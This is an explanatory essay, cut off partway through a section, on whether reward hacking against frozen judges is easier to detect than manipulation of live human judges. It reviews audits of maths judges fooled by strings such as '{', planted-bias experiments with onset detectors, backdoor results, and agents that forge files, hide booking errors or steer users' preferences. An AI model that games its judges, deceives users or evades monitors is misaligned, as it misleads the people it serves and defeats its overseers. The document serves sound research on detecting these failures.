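# Whether exploitation of a simulated human judge is easier to detect than manipulation of live human judges

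## What is being compared, and what counts as detection

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains AI systems on people's approval. The system being trained, called the agent, produces something, a person signals how good it is, and an algorithm adjusts the agent to make well-received behaviour more common. Developers use the method for goals that nobody can write down as a formula, such as a helpful answer or a readable summary. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) credits the method with the success of ChatGPT.

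Approval is a stand-in for quality, and an agent can sometimes get approval for work that isn't good. The approval may come from live people, whose reactions serve as the reward, or from a program that developers build to predict or imitate people's reactions, then freeze and train the agent against. Agents can game both. It isn't obvious which kind of gaming is easier to catch, because a frozen program is much easier to inspect than a person, but a person who has been cheated may complain.

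### Live judges and fixed human models

A live judge is a person whose reactions supply the reward and whom the agent can influence, such as a user who presses a thumbs-up button or a contractor paid to compare two answers. But people give feedback slowly. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) considered direct human reward "prohibitively expensive" for agents that need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice. They had people compare pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, fitted a predictor to the choices, and let the agent practise against the predictor. People then had to give feedback on less than 1% of what the agent did. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which people made in under an hour.

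Once developers freeze such a predictor, it becomes a fixed human model, or simulator, that stands in for a human judge. Reward models, automated judges and simulated users all fit this description, though they work differently.

A reward model is a language model that outputs a single number instead of text. Developers collect pairs of answers to the same question, along with which one a person preferred, and adjust the model until its scores make those choices as probable as possible. In the standard formula, which Lambert gives, if answer A scores d points above answer B, the model's predicted probability that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^(−d)). A tie gives 50%, a lead of one point 73%, and a lead of two points 88%. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so a single score has no fixed meaning. An answer with a top score may be excellent or may contain something that the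 model overrates, and nobody can tell which from the score alone.

An automated judge is a language model that reads instructions, a question and one or two answers, and then writes a verdict. The instructions describe what a good human judge would look for. A widely used set that Lambert reprints asks for helpfulness, accuracy and depth, and warns against favouring the longer answer. Some automated judges have a narrower job, such as those Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) studied in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, which compare an answer to a maths problem with a reference answer and mark it right or wrong. Nobody fitted these judges to any particular people's approval, so evidence from them applies only partly here. It bears directly on how well developers can audit a frozen judge, but less on whether people would recognise a bad output, since a wrong sum is easier to recognise than bad advice.

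A simulated user is a language model that writes the customer's side of a conversation with an agent and often rates the agent at the end. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) examine these two roles separately in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*.

In every arrangement, training raises a proxy score, which is distinct from the quality the score should track. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) treats rewards from people, AI judges and rule-based checkers as imperfect proxies. Simulator exploitation means scoring well with a fixed model of human judges without doing what the people it represents would want if they were well informed. Manipulation means winning a live judge's approval by misleading, pressuring or changing that person instead of by performing better. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll,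 Chan and colleagues, 2023) found no consensus on how to define manipulation, with existing definitions combining incentives, intent, covertness and harm in different proportions. The definition above does not require intent, which is especially hard to establish in a language model.

### Four meanings of detection

Somebody who calls an exploit "easy to detect" may mean any of four things, and they differ a lot in difficulty.

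The least demanding form of detection is noticing that something is wrong. In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), AI research agents had permission to game an automatic scorer and did so in 505 runs. A review panel that saw only the finished submissions cleared 33 of them, or 6.5%, so a high score alone did not make the gaming hard to spot. However, the panel was assigned to judge honesty, unlike a customer reading a confident answer.

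Finding the exploit also requires working out what the agent is doing and which feature of it the judge rewards. With a frozen judge, developers can use replay, which means running a recorded input through the same judge again, changed or unchanged, to see what determines the verdict. For example, if a reward model gives a strangely high score to a holiday plan, an engineer can remove the bold headings and score it again, then restore them and remove the compliments, and so on until the score drops. Developers can't do this with a person, because earlier readings of the plan affect how the person judges later ones.

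Detection can also mean finding the exploit before deployment, while nobody outside the laboratory relies on the agent. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, show how thoroughly a frozen judge can be searched. They had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies (a token is a word or a fragment of one) as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" For most of the models, that came to about 128,000 or 256,000 answers. The rankings differed sharply even between models from the same developer, and the models gave lower scores to references to some identity groups. Without showing any answers to users, the search exposed biases that an agent might exploit, but it did not establish that an agent would exploit them.

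Proving that no exploit remains is a different kind of task. Christian and colleagues searched exhaustively, but only through answers one token long. With a vocabulary of 256,000, there are already about 65 billion two-token answers, and real answers run to hundreds of tokens. Counting known cases can't prove that no others exist either. For *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark on which coding agents can cheat their tests, researchers checked by hand everything that a language model or an automated test had flagged and assumed that the rest was honest, so their total is a lower bound. A detector that catches every known exploit may still miss unknown ones, a problem that Wang and colleagues compare to zero-day vulnerabilities, which are security flaws that defenders do not yet know about.

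### What a second opinion can reveal

The obvious way to check a suspect judge is to ask a fresh evaluator, a person or model that took no part in training and that the agent has not influenced. Whether this helps depends on the kind of mistake behind the exploit.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) uses simulated users in a setting much like the following example. A travel assistant tries to book a flight, but the airline's system returns an error that the traveller cannot see. The assistant's reward is a rating at the end of the chat.

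Suppose a reward model supplies the rating and overrates anything laid out like a boarding pass. Training then produces an assistant that sends a box with a barcode, a gate number and the words "no seat reserved". The reward model scores this highly, although anyone who reads it can see that no seat was booked. This is a model-specific error, a mistake that the fixed human model makes and a real person would not. A fresh evaluator catches it by reading the output.

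Christiano and colleagues found a case in which only the predictor was at fault. When they trained it only on comparisons from the start of training, their agent for the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points without ever scoring any, and repeated the same volley endlessly. The comparisons in that test came from the game's true score, so they contained no human mistakes. Anyone who watched the video could see the agent's failure. Simulated users have a milder version of the problem, but it took data from real people to reveal it. Zhou and colleagues had 451 people do customer-service tasks usually run with simulated customers, and compared them with 31 simulators. The simulators were too cooperative, tended not to push back when the agent made an error, and gave consistently more favorable ratings. One of them, GPT-5.1, overrated the agent's overall performance by 18% of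 the scale.

Now suppose the assistant hides the airline's error and displays an ordinary itinerary. The reward model gives this a high score and the traveller approves, because nothing on the screen shows that the booking failed. This is a shared error, meaning one that both the fixed human model and a real person would make. A fresh evaluator who saw the same screen would make it too.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) model this case mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. In their model, a person sees only part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and prefers whichever course of events has the higher expected value under that belief. If a booked seat is worth 1 and no seat is worth 0, and a traveller who sees a clean itinerary is 90% sure of having a seat, then a hidden booking failure looks worth 0.9 and an honest error message looks worth 0. Both leave the traveller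 without a seat, but the traveller rates the concealment 0.9 higher. Lang and colleagues call the resulting behaviour deceptive inflation. They also prove that, when what happened fully determines what the person sees, a reward function fitted to unlimited comparisons matches the value each outcome appears to have to the person, up to a constant, so more data of the same kind would not remove the error. A reward model can therefore reproduce an error shared by the live judges whose choices it was trained on.

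Current agents produce falsehoods of this sort. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave agents everyday errands in simulated apps. One errand was to forward a return label, but the file was unreadable. One agent reported the problem, while another created a text file with the original filename, sent it and reported success. The forgery received a higher task-completion score on the benchmark than the honest report. The lie can be detected only by comparing it with the earlier tool output. How often agents deceive in this way depends heavily on the model. The researchers' automated auditor found no deception by Claude Opus 5 in the runs where it could reach a verdict, little by GPT-6 Astra, and the most by Gemini 3.1 Pro.

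Whether judges share an error therefore depends on what they can see. A fresh evaluator with the airline's log would catch the travel assistant immediately because the log provides extra information. A second reader with only the same screen would add nothing, however independent.

Lying to a live judge about the booking already counts as manipulation, and it is hard to detect for the same reason. But the assistant could also change what the traveller wants. After the booking fails, it could bring up the weather at the destination and the price of hotels until the traveller drops the trip, thanks it and gives it top marks. The airline's log would still show a failed booking, but the traveller would no longer want one, so the rating would reflect preferences that the assistant had changed.

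A stranger who reads that chat may well find the steering suspicious, so a fresh evaluator still has some use. But the stranger can't tell what this traveller would have wanted without the steering. Carroll and colleagues point out that people change without any manipulation, often for the better, so a change of mind is weak evidence of manipulation until someone estimates how the person would have changed anyway. They also put little trust in asking people whether a system influenced them, because people may misunderstand how the system works and the question itself can prompt a yes.

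### The case for each side

Exploits of a fixed human model are arguably easier to detect because developers can test the same unchanging judge repeatedly. They can replay any suspicious output, alter one detail at a time and see exactly what changed the score. They can audit the judge before training starts, as Lyu and colleagues did when they found automated judges that accept a lone "{" as the correct answer to a maths problem. They can also attack it offline with as many hostile inputs as their computers can generate, without harming anyone if a defence fails. An agent may sway a simulated user during a conversation, but reloading the program restores the judge exactly as it was, whereas a live judge remembers, tires and changes. Deliberately trying out manipulative tactics on people also risks harming them. And outside researchers who want to measure how a deployed system affects its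 users generally need the owner's permission, which Carroll and colleagues say owners rarely grant when the findings could embarrass them.

The opposing case is that exploitation is harder to detect when no real person receives the output. A traveller with a false confirmation finds out at the airport, demands a refund, warns others and stops using the assistant. Complaints, regret, changed behaviour and a drop in some independent measure are traces, evidence that an exploit leaves in the world, and they can alert a company that wasn't looking for a problem. A simulated traveller never goes to the airport, so when an agent exploits a fixed human model, the developers see a rising score and outputs that look good, just as they would if training had gone well. *Thoughts on Human Models* argues that selection for a model of human approval makes human inspection a less independent check, so inspecting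 the outputs by eye may not help much. The replay tools help only someone who already has a reason to test a particular output. On this view, with a fixed human model there may be no such reason until the agent is in use and real travellers start missing flights.

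## Seven automated judges audited before training began

Developers can tell before training which outputs to suspect with at least one kind of frozen judge. The best evidence comes from Lyu and colleagues, who recorded in advance their predictions of which flaws in a judge an agent would exploit.

### How the experiment worked

Their agent is a small language model, with 1.5 billion parameters, that learns to solve maths problems whose answers are whole numbers. Its only reward is an automated judge's yes or no to the final answer. At each of a run's 300 training steps, the agent answers 32 problems eight times each, and the algorithm reinforces the responses that score above the average for their problem. A separate rule-based checker also marks the answers so that the researchers can tell when the judge is wrong, but its marks don't affect training.

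The judges are good at ordinary marking. The six tested on the agent's own answers had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on right answers and on wrong ones) of 0.93 to 0.99. But they fail on responses that don't attempt the problem. One judge accepts a lone "{" on 63% of problems, and on 90% of problems another accepts a response that only asserts that the answer is correct and provable. These are model-specific errors, since no maths teacher would give a mark for either response.

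The audit covered 14 patterns of this sort, and the most important ones came from training runs that had gone wrong. Thirteen are from Huang, Zeng and colleagues' *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025). In one of their runs, an agent began submitting single symbols or long stretches of gibberish. They noticed because the judge's scores rose sharply after about 450 rounds and no longer matched those from GPT-4o, which they used as a second marker. They then devised more patterns like these. The fourteenth, an opener such as "Thought process:" with nothing after it, is from Zhao, Liu and colleagues' *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025). They discovered it when an agent's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. Lyu and colleagues could therefore audit for these flaws before training partly because others had already seen agents exploit them.

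For each judge and pattern, they submitted an example of the pattern as the answer to 471 problems. The share of these answers that the judge accepted is its false-positive rate for the pattern. The audits took about 12 hours on one graphics card.

### Exposure

A flaw matters only if the agent stumbles on it. Training reinforces things the agent has already tried, so a string that the judge always accepts is harmless as long as the agent never writes it. Lyu and colleagues therefore combine the two rates into a quantity they call exposure:

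exposure = responses per step × how often the agent produces the pattern × the judge's false-positive rate for it

This is the expected number of rewards a pattern earns per step at the start of training. Suppose the agent produces one pattern 2% of the time and the judge accepts it 30% of the time. With 256 responses per step, that pattern earns 256 × 0.02 × 0.30, or about 1.5 rewards. A second pattern that the agent produces 1% of the time and the judge accepts 90% of the time earns about 2.3. The agent should exploit the second pattern first, even though it initially produces the first twice as often.

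The agent doesn't always exploit the more permissive flaw first. In one run it made a false claim of authority ("After analyzing this problem with my advanced algorithms, the answer is correct") 2.1% of the time, and the judge accepted it 61% of the time. The judge accepted the bare assurance of provability 90% of the time, but the agent produced it only 0.6% of the time. The claim of authority had the higher exposure, 3.3 against 1.4, and the agent exploited it first.

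The pattern with the highest exposure should be exploited first, probably because exploitation sets in after a few hundred rewards and that pattern collects them fastest. Lyu and colleagues date the onset from the first of two consecutive tests at which wrong but accepted answers of one pattern have risen by at least five percentage points. Patterns that reached onset first had earned between 234 and 804 rewards beforehand. The waiting time is close to inversely proportional to exposure, so doubling the exposure roughly halves the wait. For the run with the claim of authority, the researchers predicted onset at step 82, with a 90% range of 44 to 153, and it came at step 60.

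### What the predictions got right

The agent exploited the judge in 12 of the main experiment's 36 runs. Exposure correctly predicted the first exploited pattern in all 12, while the false-positive rate alone predicted it in 6 and the agent's habits alone in 2. In five of those runs, the first exploited pattern was neither the one the judge accepted most often nor the one the agent produced most often.

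A second measure, the AUROC, is the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen pattern that an agent exploits above a randomly chosen one that it doesn't. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

| Score available before training | First exploit named (12 runs) | AUROC (24 core runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 | 0.974 |
| False-positive rate alone | 6 | 0.937 |
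| How often the agent produces the pattern | 2 | 0.847 |
| Judge's accuracy on ordinary answers | cannot rank patterns | 0.379 |

The false-positive rate alone does well on this measure, partly because many of the comparisons are easy. One of the four core judges almost never accepted any of the strings, and the agent never exploited it. A developer who audits only the judge will learn which flaws are dangerous but will often be wrong about which one comes first.

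Accuracy on ordinary answers was worse than chance at predicting which judges agents would exploit. The clearest example is a pair of judges, one of which Huang and colleagues had made by training the other further on marking. The extra training raised balanced accuracy on the agent's answers from 0.933 to 0.979, but it also raised the share of problems on which the judge accepts "{" as an answer from 13% to 63%. On hard problems, agents exploited the retrained judge in all three runs and the original in one of three. Huang and colleagues had seen the same reversal in their own training runs.

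All the exploitation happened on hard problems, which the untrained agent had solved once or twice in eight tries. The training algorithm explains much of this. It gives a rewarded response more weight when fewer of the eight responses to the same problem are rewarded. If the judge accepts a share q of them, each accepted response gets a weight of √(7(1 − q)/(8q)), which is about 2.5 when the judge accepts one in eight and about 0.5 when it accepts six. On easy problems, honest answers already earn most of the rewards, so an exploit gains little. On hard problems, an exploit may be the only response in its group to earn a reward. Lyu and colleagues compared 12 pairs of runs that differed only in the set of problems. In seven pairs the agent exploited the judge on the hard set alone, and in none did it do so on the easy set alone. The two sets also came from different mixtures of sources,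 so difficulty may not be the whole explanation.

They then made predictions for ten more runs. In six, they arranged for exposure and one of its two ingredients to predict different winners. Exposure predicted the winner correctly in all six, and exploitation began within the predicted range each time. In the other four, they simulated a patch by adding a rule that rejected one of the known patterns. Exposure correctly predicted three of the four winners, and the false-positive rate predicted none. Patching the pattern that had originally won delayed exploitation by only 10 steps in one run and 20 in another before the agent exploited something else, so a developer who fixed only the worst flaw and continued training would gain very little time.

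### What the audit leaves out

Only 19 of 174,760 responses from the untouched model matched any of the 14 patterns. Even if a judge had accepted all 19, exposure would have been below 0.03, and no pattern in the main runs took off at an exposure below 1.92. Lyu and colleagues therefore seeded the agent with exploits by first fine-tuning it on 2,000 examples, about a quarter of which they had replaced with the exploit strings. In the six later runs with two patterns each, the share was 3% to 3.8%. Three control runs without seeding showed no exploitation. The experiment is strong evidence about which exploit prevails once several are present, but much weaker evidence about how an agent first acquires exploits.

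However, agents can also learn to exploit a judge without any seeding. In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) trained an even smaller model this way against a larger judge. The agent exploited the judge heavily in 5 of 10 runs on one set of maths problems and in 3 of 10 on another. Most of the wrong answers that the judge accepted were completely empty.

Exposure also describes only the agent that enters training, and training changes the agent. In three of the six two-pattern runs, the losing pattern later broke out and replaced the winner by the end. These patterns had starting exposures between 0.89 and 1.46, which would have looked safe. Once the winning exploit fills most of each group of eight, the group's average reward is high, and another pattern can gain only if the judge accepts it even more often. In every run with a later outbreak, the pattern that broke out later had the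 higher false-positive rate. To predict which pattern might break out second, an auditor should therefore give that rate more weight than exposure does.

A frozen judge's false-positive rate may still change during training, especially when the wrong answers look like real work rather than a fixed string like "{". Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a model on its own verdicts about school maths answers, with no reference answers to consult. The original, frozen judge accepted 65% of the model's wrong answers from before a round of training and 89% of those from after it. The number of wrong answers had hardly changed, but they had become tidier. An audit of the first batch would have badly understated the problem. A panel of three judges from different developers, all of which had to agree, still accepted 55% of the later wrong answers. Having the judge commit to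 its own solution before it used the agent's cut the rate at which it accepted wrong answers from 72% to about 1%.

An audit's results also depend on whether the developer has frozen the judge's prompt and the software around it. Zhao and colleagues found that one large model accepted their ten empty strings 88% of the time on a set of school maths problems. When they deleted the question from the prompt and left only the response and the reference answer, the figure fell to zero. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a failure that involved the software. An automatic optimiser, meant to rewrite a judge's instructions so that its ratings of code came closer to reference ratings, replaced the whole scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge then wrote prose without any ratings, and the program that read the ratings fell back on a default of 3 out of 5. The average error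 improved from 0.96 to 0.92 because 3 happened to be nearer the human average. Nobody could have found this flaw by testing the judge alone. Lyu and colleagues avoided the problem with a simple but easily forgotten precaution, using the same prompt, settings and answer format in the audit as in training.

### Flaws that nobody has listed

An audit can set an upper limit on the risk from each pattern it lists. Lyu and colleagues sampled 4,000 responses from each starting agent on each set of problems. If a pattern never appears in those 4,000 responses, then with 95% confidence the agent produces it less than 0.075% of the time. Even if the judge always accepted the pattern, its exposure would be at most 256 × 0.00075, or 0.19. That is about a tenth of the lowest exposure at which any pattern in the main runs began to increase rapidly.

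This works only for patterns that someone has thought of. Counting a pattern requires a detector for it, and measuring its false-positive rate requires an example to submit. In principle, an auditor could instead count every wrong answer that the judge accepts. That would catch an exploit no one had thought of if the agent was already producing it. But the count would also include the judge's ordinary marking mistakes, and a rare exploit could easily go unnoticed among them.

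An audit also requires the auditor to know which answers are wrong. Lyu and colleagues had a reference answer for every problem, but a developer auditing a reward model for travel advice would not. The developer could still write a false itinerary and check whether the reward model scores it highly. An audit can therefore find errors that people share with the reward model, provided the auditor thinks to test for them. If the developer sampled the agent's own itineraries instead, they would need the airline's records to tell which were false.

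To search for unlisted flaws automatically, Li and colleagues had a language model propose short, natural-looking strings and kept the ones that changed a judge's verdict from no to yes. One specialised judge almost never accepted the ten strings that Zhao and colleagues had collected, so an auditor with only that list would have called it safe. But in three of four test sets, the judge accepted at least one string from the search's larger collection on nearly every problem.

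However, the judge was safe in training, at least with the small agent Li and colleagues tried. That agent never wrote the strings that fooled the judge, so it never earned a reward for them. This is what we would expect from exposure, and it is a reason not to be alarmed by every weakness a search finds.

Another judge from the same study had the opposite problem. It accepted even the searched strings on under 4% of problems, yet agents exploited it in all five runs. When a response broke off before reaching an answer, the judge supplied an answer in its own reasoning and then approved it. No list of magic strings would have revealed this flaw, because no particular string triggered it. A low false-positive rate on such a list shows only that the judge rarely accepts the strings on it.

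Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, makes this point about software that checks maths answers, code and structured commands. Ray generated hundreds of bad submissions, found that deliberately buggy checkers accepted more than half of them, and wrote stricter versions that accepted none. Ray notes that this result covers only the generated cases. Accepting none can even mean that the test failed. One existing validator accepted none of 80 bad commands only because it couldn't parse any of them.

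A more flexible approach is to train an attacker. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) trains one model to exploit a frozen reward model and another to recognise the exploits. The attacker can work offline and find exploits that nobody has listed, but only those its particular training happens to lead it to.

### Planted flaws

The mathematical result in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) concerns sabotage, although it seems to make auditing automated judges futile in general. In the paper's example, a bank hires an outside company to train a program for approving loans. The company can hide a backdoor in the program, so that a tiny change to any application flips the decision.

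One of their constructions uses digital signatures, the cryptographic codes that prove who sent a message. The company adds a component that checks whether an application contains a valid signature, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, and overrides the normal decision if it does. Only someone with the company's secret key can produce a valid signature, so an auditor without the key has no feasible way to find even one application on which the doctored program behaves differently from the original. A second construction, for a simple type of neural network, is even harder to detect. An auditor who can read all the weights and training data still cannot tell whether there is a backdoor. Both results rest on standard assumptions in cryptography.

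So a developer who gets a frozen judge from somebody untrustworthy can't certify it by testing it. Goldwasser and colleagues note that anyone can potentially exploit a naturally occurring error, whereas a backdoor requires the key. An agent that learns by trial and error doesn't have the key, and if auditors can't find a valid signature by searching, neither can the agent. It therefore has practically no chance of triggering the backdoor unless someone who holds the key gives it an example. If an agent can find an ordinary flaw by producing answers and seeing which get rewarded, an auditor with a copy of the agent and the judge could in principle find it the same way, though this might take a full trial run with someone watching for the moment exploitation begins. The proof gives no reason to think that ordinary flaws are undetectable, but it doesn't show that they are easy to find.

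A saboteur might also have less control than the company in the bank example, and might only be able to slip false preferences into a reward model's training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that a backdoor planted purely through false labels can't have the protection of a secret key. If the attacker's examples were enough to teach the model the hidden rule, a defender with access to the model and equally many labelled examples can learn the rule too. But the defender needs examples of the trigger, and getting them generally means that someone has already noticed something odd. However, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, show that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without ever finding out whether there was one.

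### The same audit on a person

A developer would need a live judge's false-positive rate to calculate exposure, but a person's rate isn't fixed. Repeating the audit by Lyu and colleagues on a human marker would mean showing them 6,594 worthless answers (14 patterns for each of 471 problems). The marker would realize what was going on by the second "{" and would be bored and careless by the thousandth answer, so the measured rate would be a poor estimate of how they marked at the start.

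Some of this instability makes people harder to exploit. A frozen judge that accepts "{" at step 1 will still accept it at step 300, after thousands of repetitions, while a person would notice the trick almost immediately. Fatigue, however, makes people easier to exploit. Suppose a reviewer accepts a plausible but wrong summary 10% of the time in the morning and 30% of the time late in the afternoon. The acceptance rate triples over the day even though the agent hasn't changed.

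Influence is the hardest case for an auditor, because the agent can change the false-positive rate. If an assistant flatters its users, or earns their trust with a few good answers, they may check the next one less carefully. The rate then depends on what the agent has already done to the person, so no measurement made before training can include this effect. Zhou's judge was frozen, so only a change in the answers could make it more generous. A live judge may become more generous because the answers improved, because they became more misleading, or because the person changed, and the developer can't use replay to find out which.

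## Biases planted in a judge, and the search for the moment exploitation begins

Exploits that get past an audit may still show up during training, in the log of what the agent wrote and how the judge scored it. To measure how well anyone can spot them there, researchers need training runs in which they know when exploitation began. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, produced such runs by planting a known bias in an automated judge. (They are a different team from the Wang and colleagues who wrote the survey of reward hacking.)

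### Adding a known bias

Their judge marks each answer from 0 to 1 against a rubric, a list of what a good answer should contain. This is the clean score. A second automated judge looks only for one arbitrary feature, such as a sentence in which the answer praises itself, and awards a bonus when it finds one:

biased score = clean score + α × b

Here b is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it isn't, and α is the size of the bonus, which was 0.5 in the main runs. The agent's reward is the total, so an answer worth 0.6 that ends by praising itself scores 1.1, more than a perfect answer that doesn't.

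The team planted four biases, one per run, which favoured certain words, kindly phrases, self-praise and a rigid three-part layout. They tested each bias on two kinds of task, following detailed writing instructions and answering health questions. The favoured wording was "empower" and related words in the writing tasks, and closings such as "feel free to ask" in the health questions. The agent, a language model with 4 billion parameters, came to exploit the bias in six of the eight settings. The exceptions were kindly phrases in the writing tasks and the layout in the health questions. Wang and colleagues suspect that the agent produced those features too rarely for training to reinforce them, which would fit the exposure formula of Lyu and colleagues.

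Exploitation develops gradually, so the team needed a rule for when it starts. They required two signals to cross their thresholds together. The first is the average gap between biased and clean scores at a given step. Because each bonus is worth 0.5, an average gap of 0.10 means a fifth of the outputs receive it. The second is the share of top-scoring outputs (0.99 or above) in which a simple text-matching rule finds the feature. The team smoothed both signals over five steps and tried three thresholds for the gap, from 0.08 to 0.12, and four for the share, from 15% to 30%. Each of the 12 threshold pairs gives a possible starting step for each run. The team took the most common of these steps as the onset, and the earliest and latest as the ends of an interval around it.

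| Task and planted bias | Odds ratio, first 60 steps | Onset (step) | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health, kindly phrases | 1.02 | 68 | 68–79 |
| Health, "feel free" closings | 0.91 | 91 | 91–95 |
| Health, self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 460–466 |
| Writing, "empower" | 1.09 | 116 | 115–161 |
| Writing, three-part layout | 0.86 | 301 | 301–443 |
| Writing, self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 478–492 |

### Why some biases take hold early

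The odds ratio in the table measures whether a feature tends to accompany good work. The odds of something with probability p are p / (1 − p). Wang and colleagues divided the odds that a successful answer (one with a clean score above 0.5) contained the feature by the same odds for an unsuccessful answer. They used only the first 60 steps, before exploitation had begun in any run. A ratio of 1 means the feature is equally common in both groups. A ratio of 0.53 could mean that 10% of unsuccessful answers praise themselves and about 5.6% of successful ones do.

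Within each kind of task, exploitation begins earlier when the odds ratio is higher. The proposed explanation is that training reinforces everything in a well-scored answer, so a feature that often appears in good answers spreads along with them, while one that mostly appears in bad answers spreads only because of the bonus. If the first biases to take hold are those that accompany good work, an early exploit will resemble success because it is mixed with real improvement. Someone who reads a sample of high-scoring answers will find good answers that happen to share a phrase.

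The evidence for this is thin, though. Three runs on each task would fall into the right order by chance one time in 36. The highest ratio is only 1.09, so even the early biases barely accompanied good work. The clearer pattern is that self-praise, which accompanied bad work, came late. The team repeated two of the runs with other bonus sizes and reported that the relationship held. But with a bonus of 0.3, the layout had a higher ratio than the "feel free" closings (0.88 against 0.79) and a much later onset (step 316 against step 133). The same reversal occurred with a bonus of 1.0. Those two runs involve different tasks, which may explain the reversal, but a developer couldn't safely use the odds ratio to predict which bias will appear first.

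Once exploitation starts, it can spread quickly. In the main run with "feel free" closings, the share of answers containing the feature went from 20% to 60% in 18 steps, so a developer who looked at samples every 50 steps could miss the entire rise. But the three-part layout took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%, whatever the size of the bonus. The layout probably spread slowly because it is hard for such a small model to produce. When the team asked the untrained agent for each feature, it produced the layout 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time.

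### A clean score that only an experimenter has

The damage from exploitation was easy to overlook. On the health benchmark, the model scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a planted bias. The agent that exploited "feel free" closings scored 44.4, and the one that exploited kindly phrases scored 43.2. Both lost most of the benefit of training but still improved on the starting model. A developer with no unbiased run for comparison would probably have called either a modest success. Only the self-praising agent, at 36.1, clearly got worse.

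Arena-Hard, a general benchmark that uses an automated judge to compare pairs of answers, was even less help. The agent that exploited kindly phrases scored 10.7, slightly above the 10.6 of the agent trained without a bias. The agent that had learned self-praise on the writing tasks scored 10.5, against 8.5 for its unbiased counterpart, even though it was far worse at following instructions (23.7 against 33.3). Wang and colleagues suggest that the benchmark's judge favors the same patterns that the planted bias rewarded. If so, an evaluator that took no part in training can still share the error. The benchmark did detect some exploitation, since the self-praising health agent's score fell to 8.5.

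In the experiment, subtracting the clean score from the biased one reveals the exploitation. In ordinary training, the judge produces a single score that mixes quality and bias. A developer who could calculate the bias separately would remove it from the reward. Two of the main detectors in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) have the same limitation. They compare the proxy score with a measurement of the true objective, which is possible in video games and robot simulators but not for travel advice.

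The clean score also comes from an automated judge and includes whatever biases that judge already had. Two members of the team marked answers from 24 training steps by hand, and their marks differed from the judge's by 0.095 on average. This disagreement weakens the claim that quality stalled or fell during training, though the benchmark results support that claim independently. The gap used to date the onset is unaffected, because the clean score cancels out in the subtraction and leaves only the bonus.

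### Finding the onset from a training log

The detectors in the experiment did not have access to the clean score. The main log held what a developer would have in a real run: the step number, the prompt, the rubric, the agent's output and the total score.

The team's detector is a language model with tools for reading the log, counting patterns and running code. It compares early outputs with late ones, proposes a feature that may have changed, measures how common that feature is at various steps, and then searches more finely around the point where it begins to rise. The team compared this detector with Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent from Anthropic, which had the same log and instructions to look for reward hacking. They also tested two simpler monitors that read the agent's reasoning and answers in three examples at each of 16 evenly spaced steps. These monitors had no tools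 and could not choose other examples to read, but one of them could also see the score.

| Detector | Runs detected (of 6) | Total steps outside the onset intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Team's detector, better version | 6 | 11 |
| Team's detector, other version | 6 | 20 |
| Claude Code with Qwen3.5-plus | 6 | 80 |
| Claude Code with Sonnet | 6 | 86 |
| Claude Code with Opus | 6 | 224 |
| Claude Code with Haiku | 6 | 329 |
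| Fixed monitor | 3 | 172 in those 3 |
| Fixed monitor with score | 3 | 255 in those 3 |

The better version of the team's detector picked a step inside the interval in four runs and missed by five or six steps in the other two. Claude Code detected exploitation every time but dated it less accurately. The ranking depends heavily on single mistakes. Haiku's total error would fall from 329 steps to 27 without one run, in which it flagged lengthening answers long before the self-praise began. The fairest comparison is between the team's better detector and the version of Claude Code that used the same underlying model, and there the team's detector had a clear advantage.

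All three runs that the fixed monitors missed were health runs. A single health answer that ends by inviting more questions isn't suspicious. A reader can spot the exploit only by comparing many such answers with earlier ones and seeing that nearly all now end the same way. Giving the monitor the score didn't help, which is unsurprising because the exploit raises the score just as good work would.

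There are three reasons to be careful about these successes. Wang and colleagues ran the comparison only on the six runs with exploitation, so it doesn't show how often a detector would raise a false alarm in healthy training. The two runs in which the agent never exploited the bias would have been an obvious test. The detectors also worked from finished logs, including final outputs in which the feature was everywhere. Dating the onset this way is much easier than raising the alarm at step 70 of a run still in progress. Finally, a detector can date the onset correctly but misidentify the exploit. One version placed the start of self-praise in the health run within a step of the onset, but described the exploit as a formatting template.

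With a frozen judge, a developer could correct that last mistake by removing the self-praise and changing the layout separately, then replaying each version to see whether the score drops. A company could also search a log of users' ratings for habits that are spreading, since that doesn't require a frozen judge. But to test a suspicion, it would have to show different versions to different users, which takes many people and exposes some of them to the exploit.

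### Reading the judge's internal representations

Detectors can also use a frozen reward model's internal representations, which no log contains. These are the long lists of numbers the model computes from each answer before scoring it, and they may distinguish two answers that get the same score. Such detectors need examples of normal answers for comparison, and the choice of examples largely determines what they can catch.

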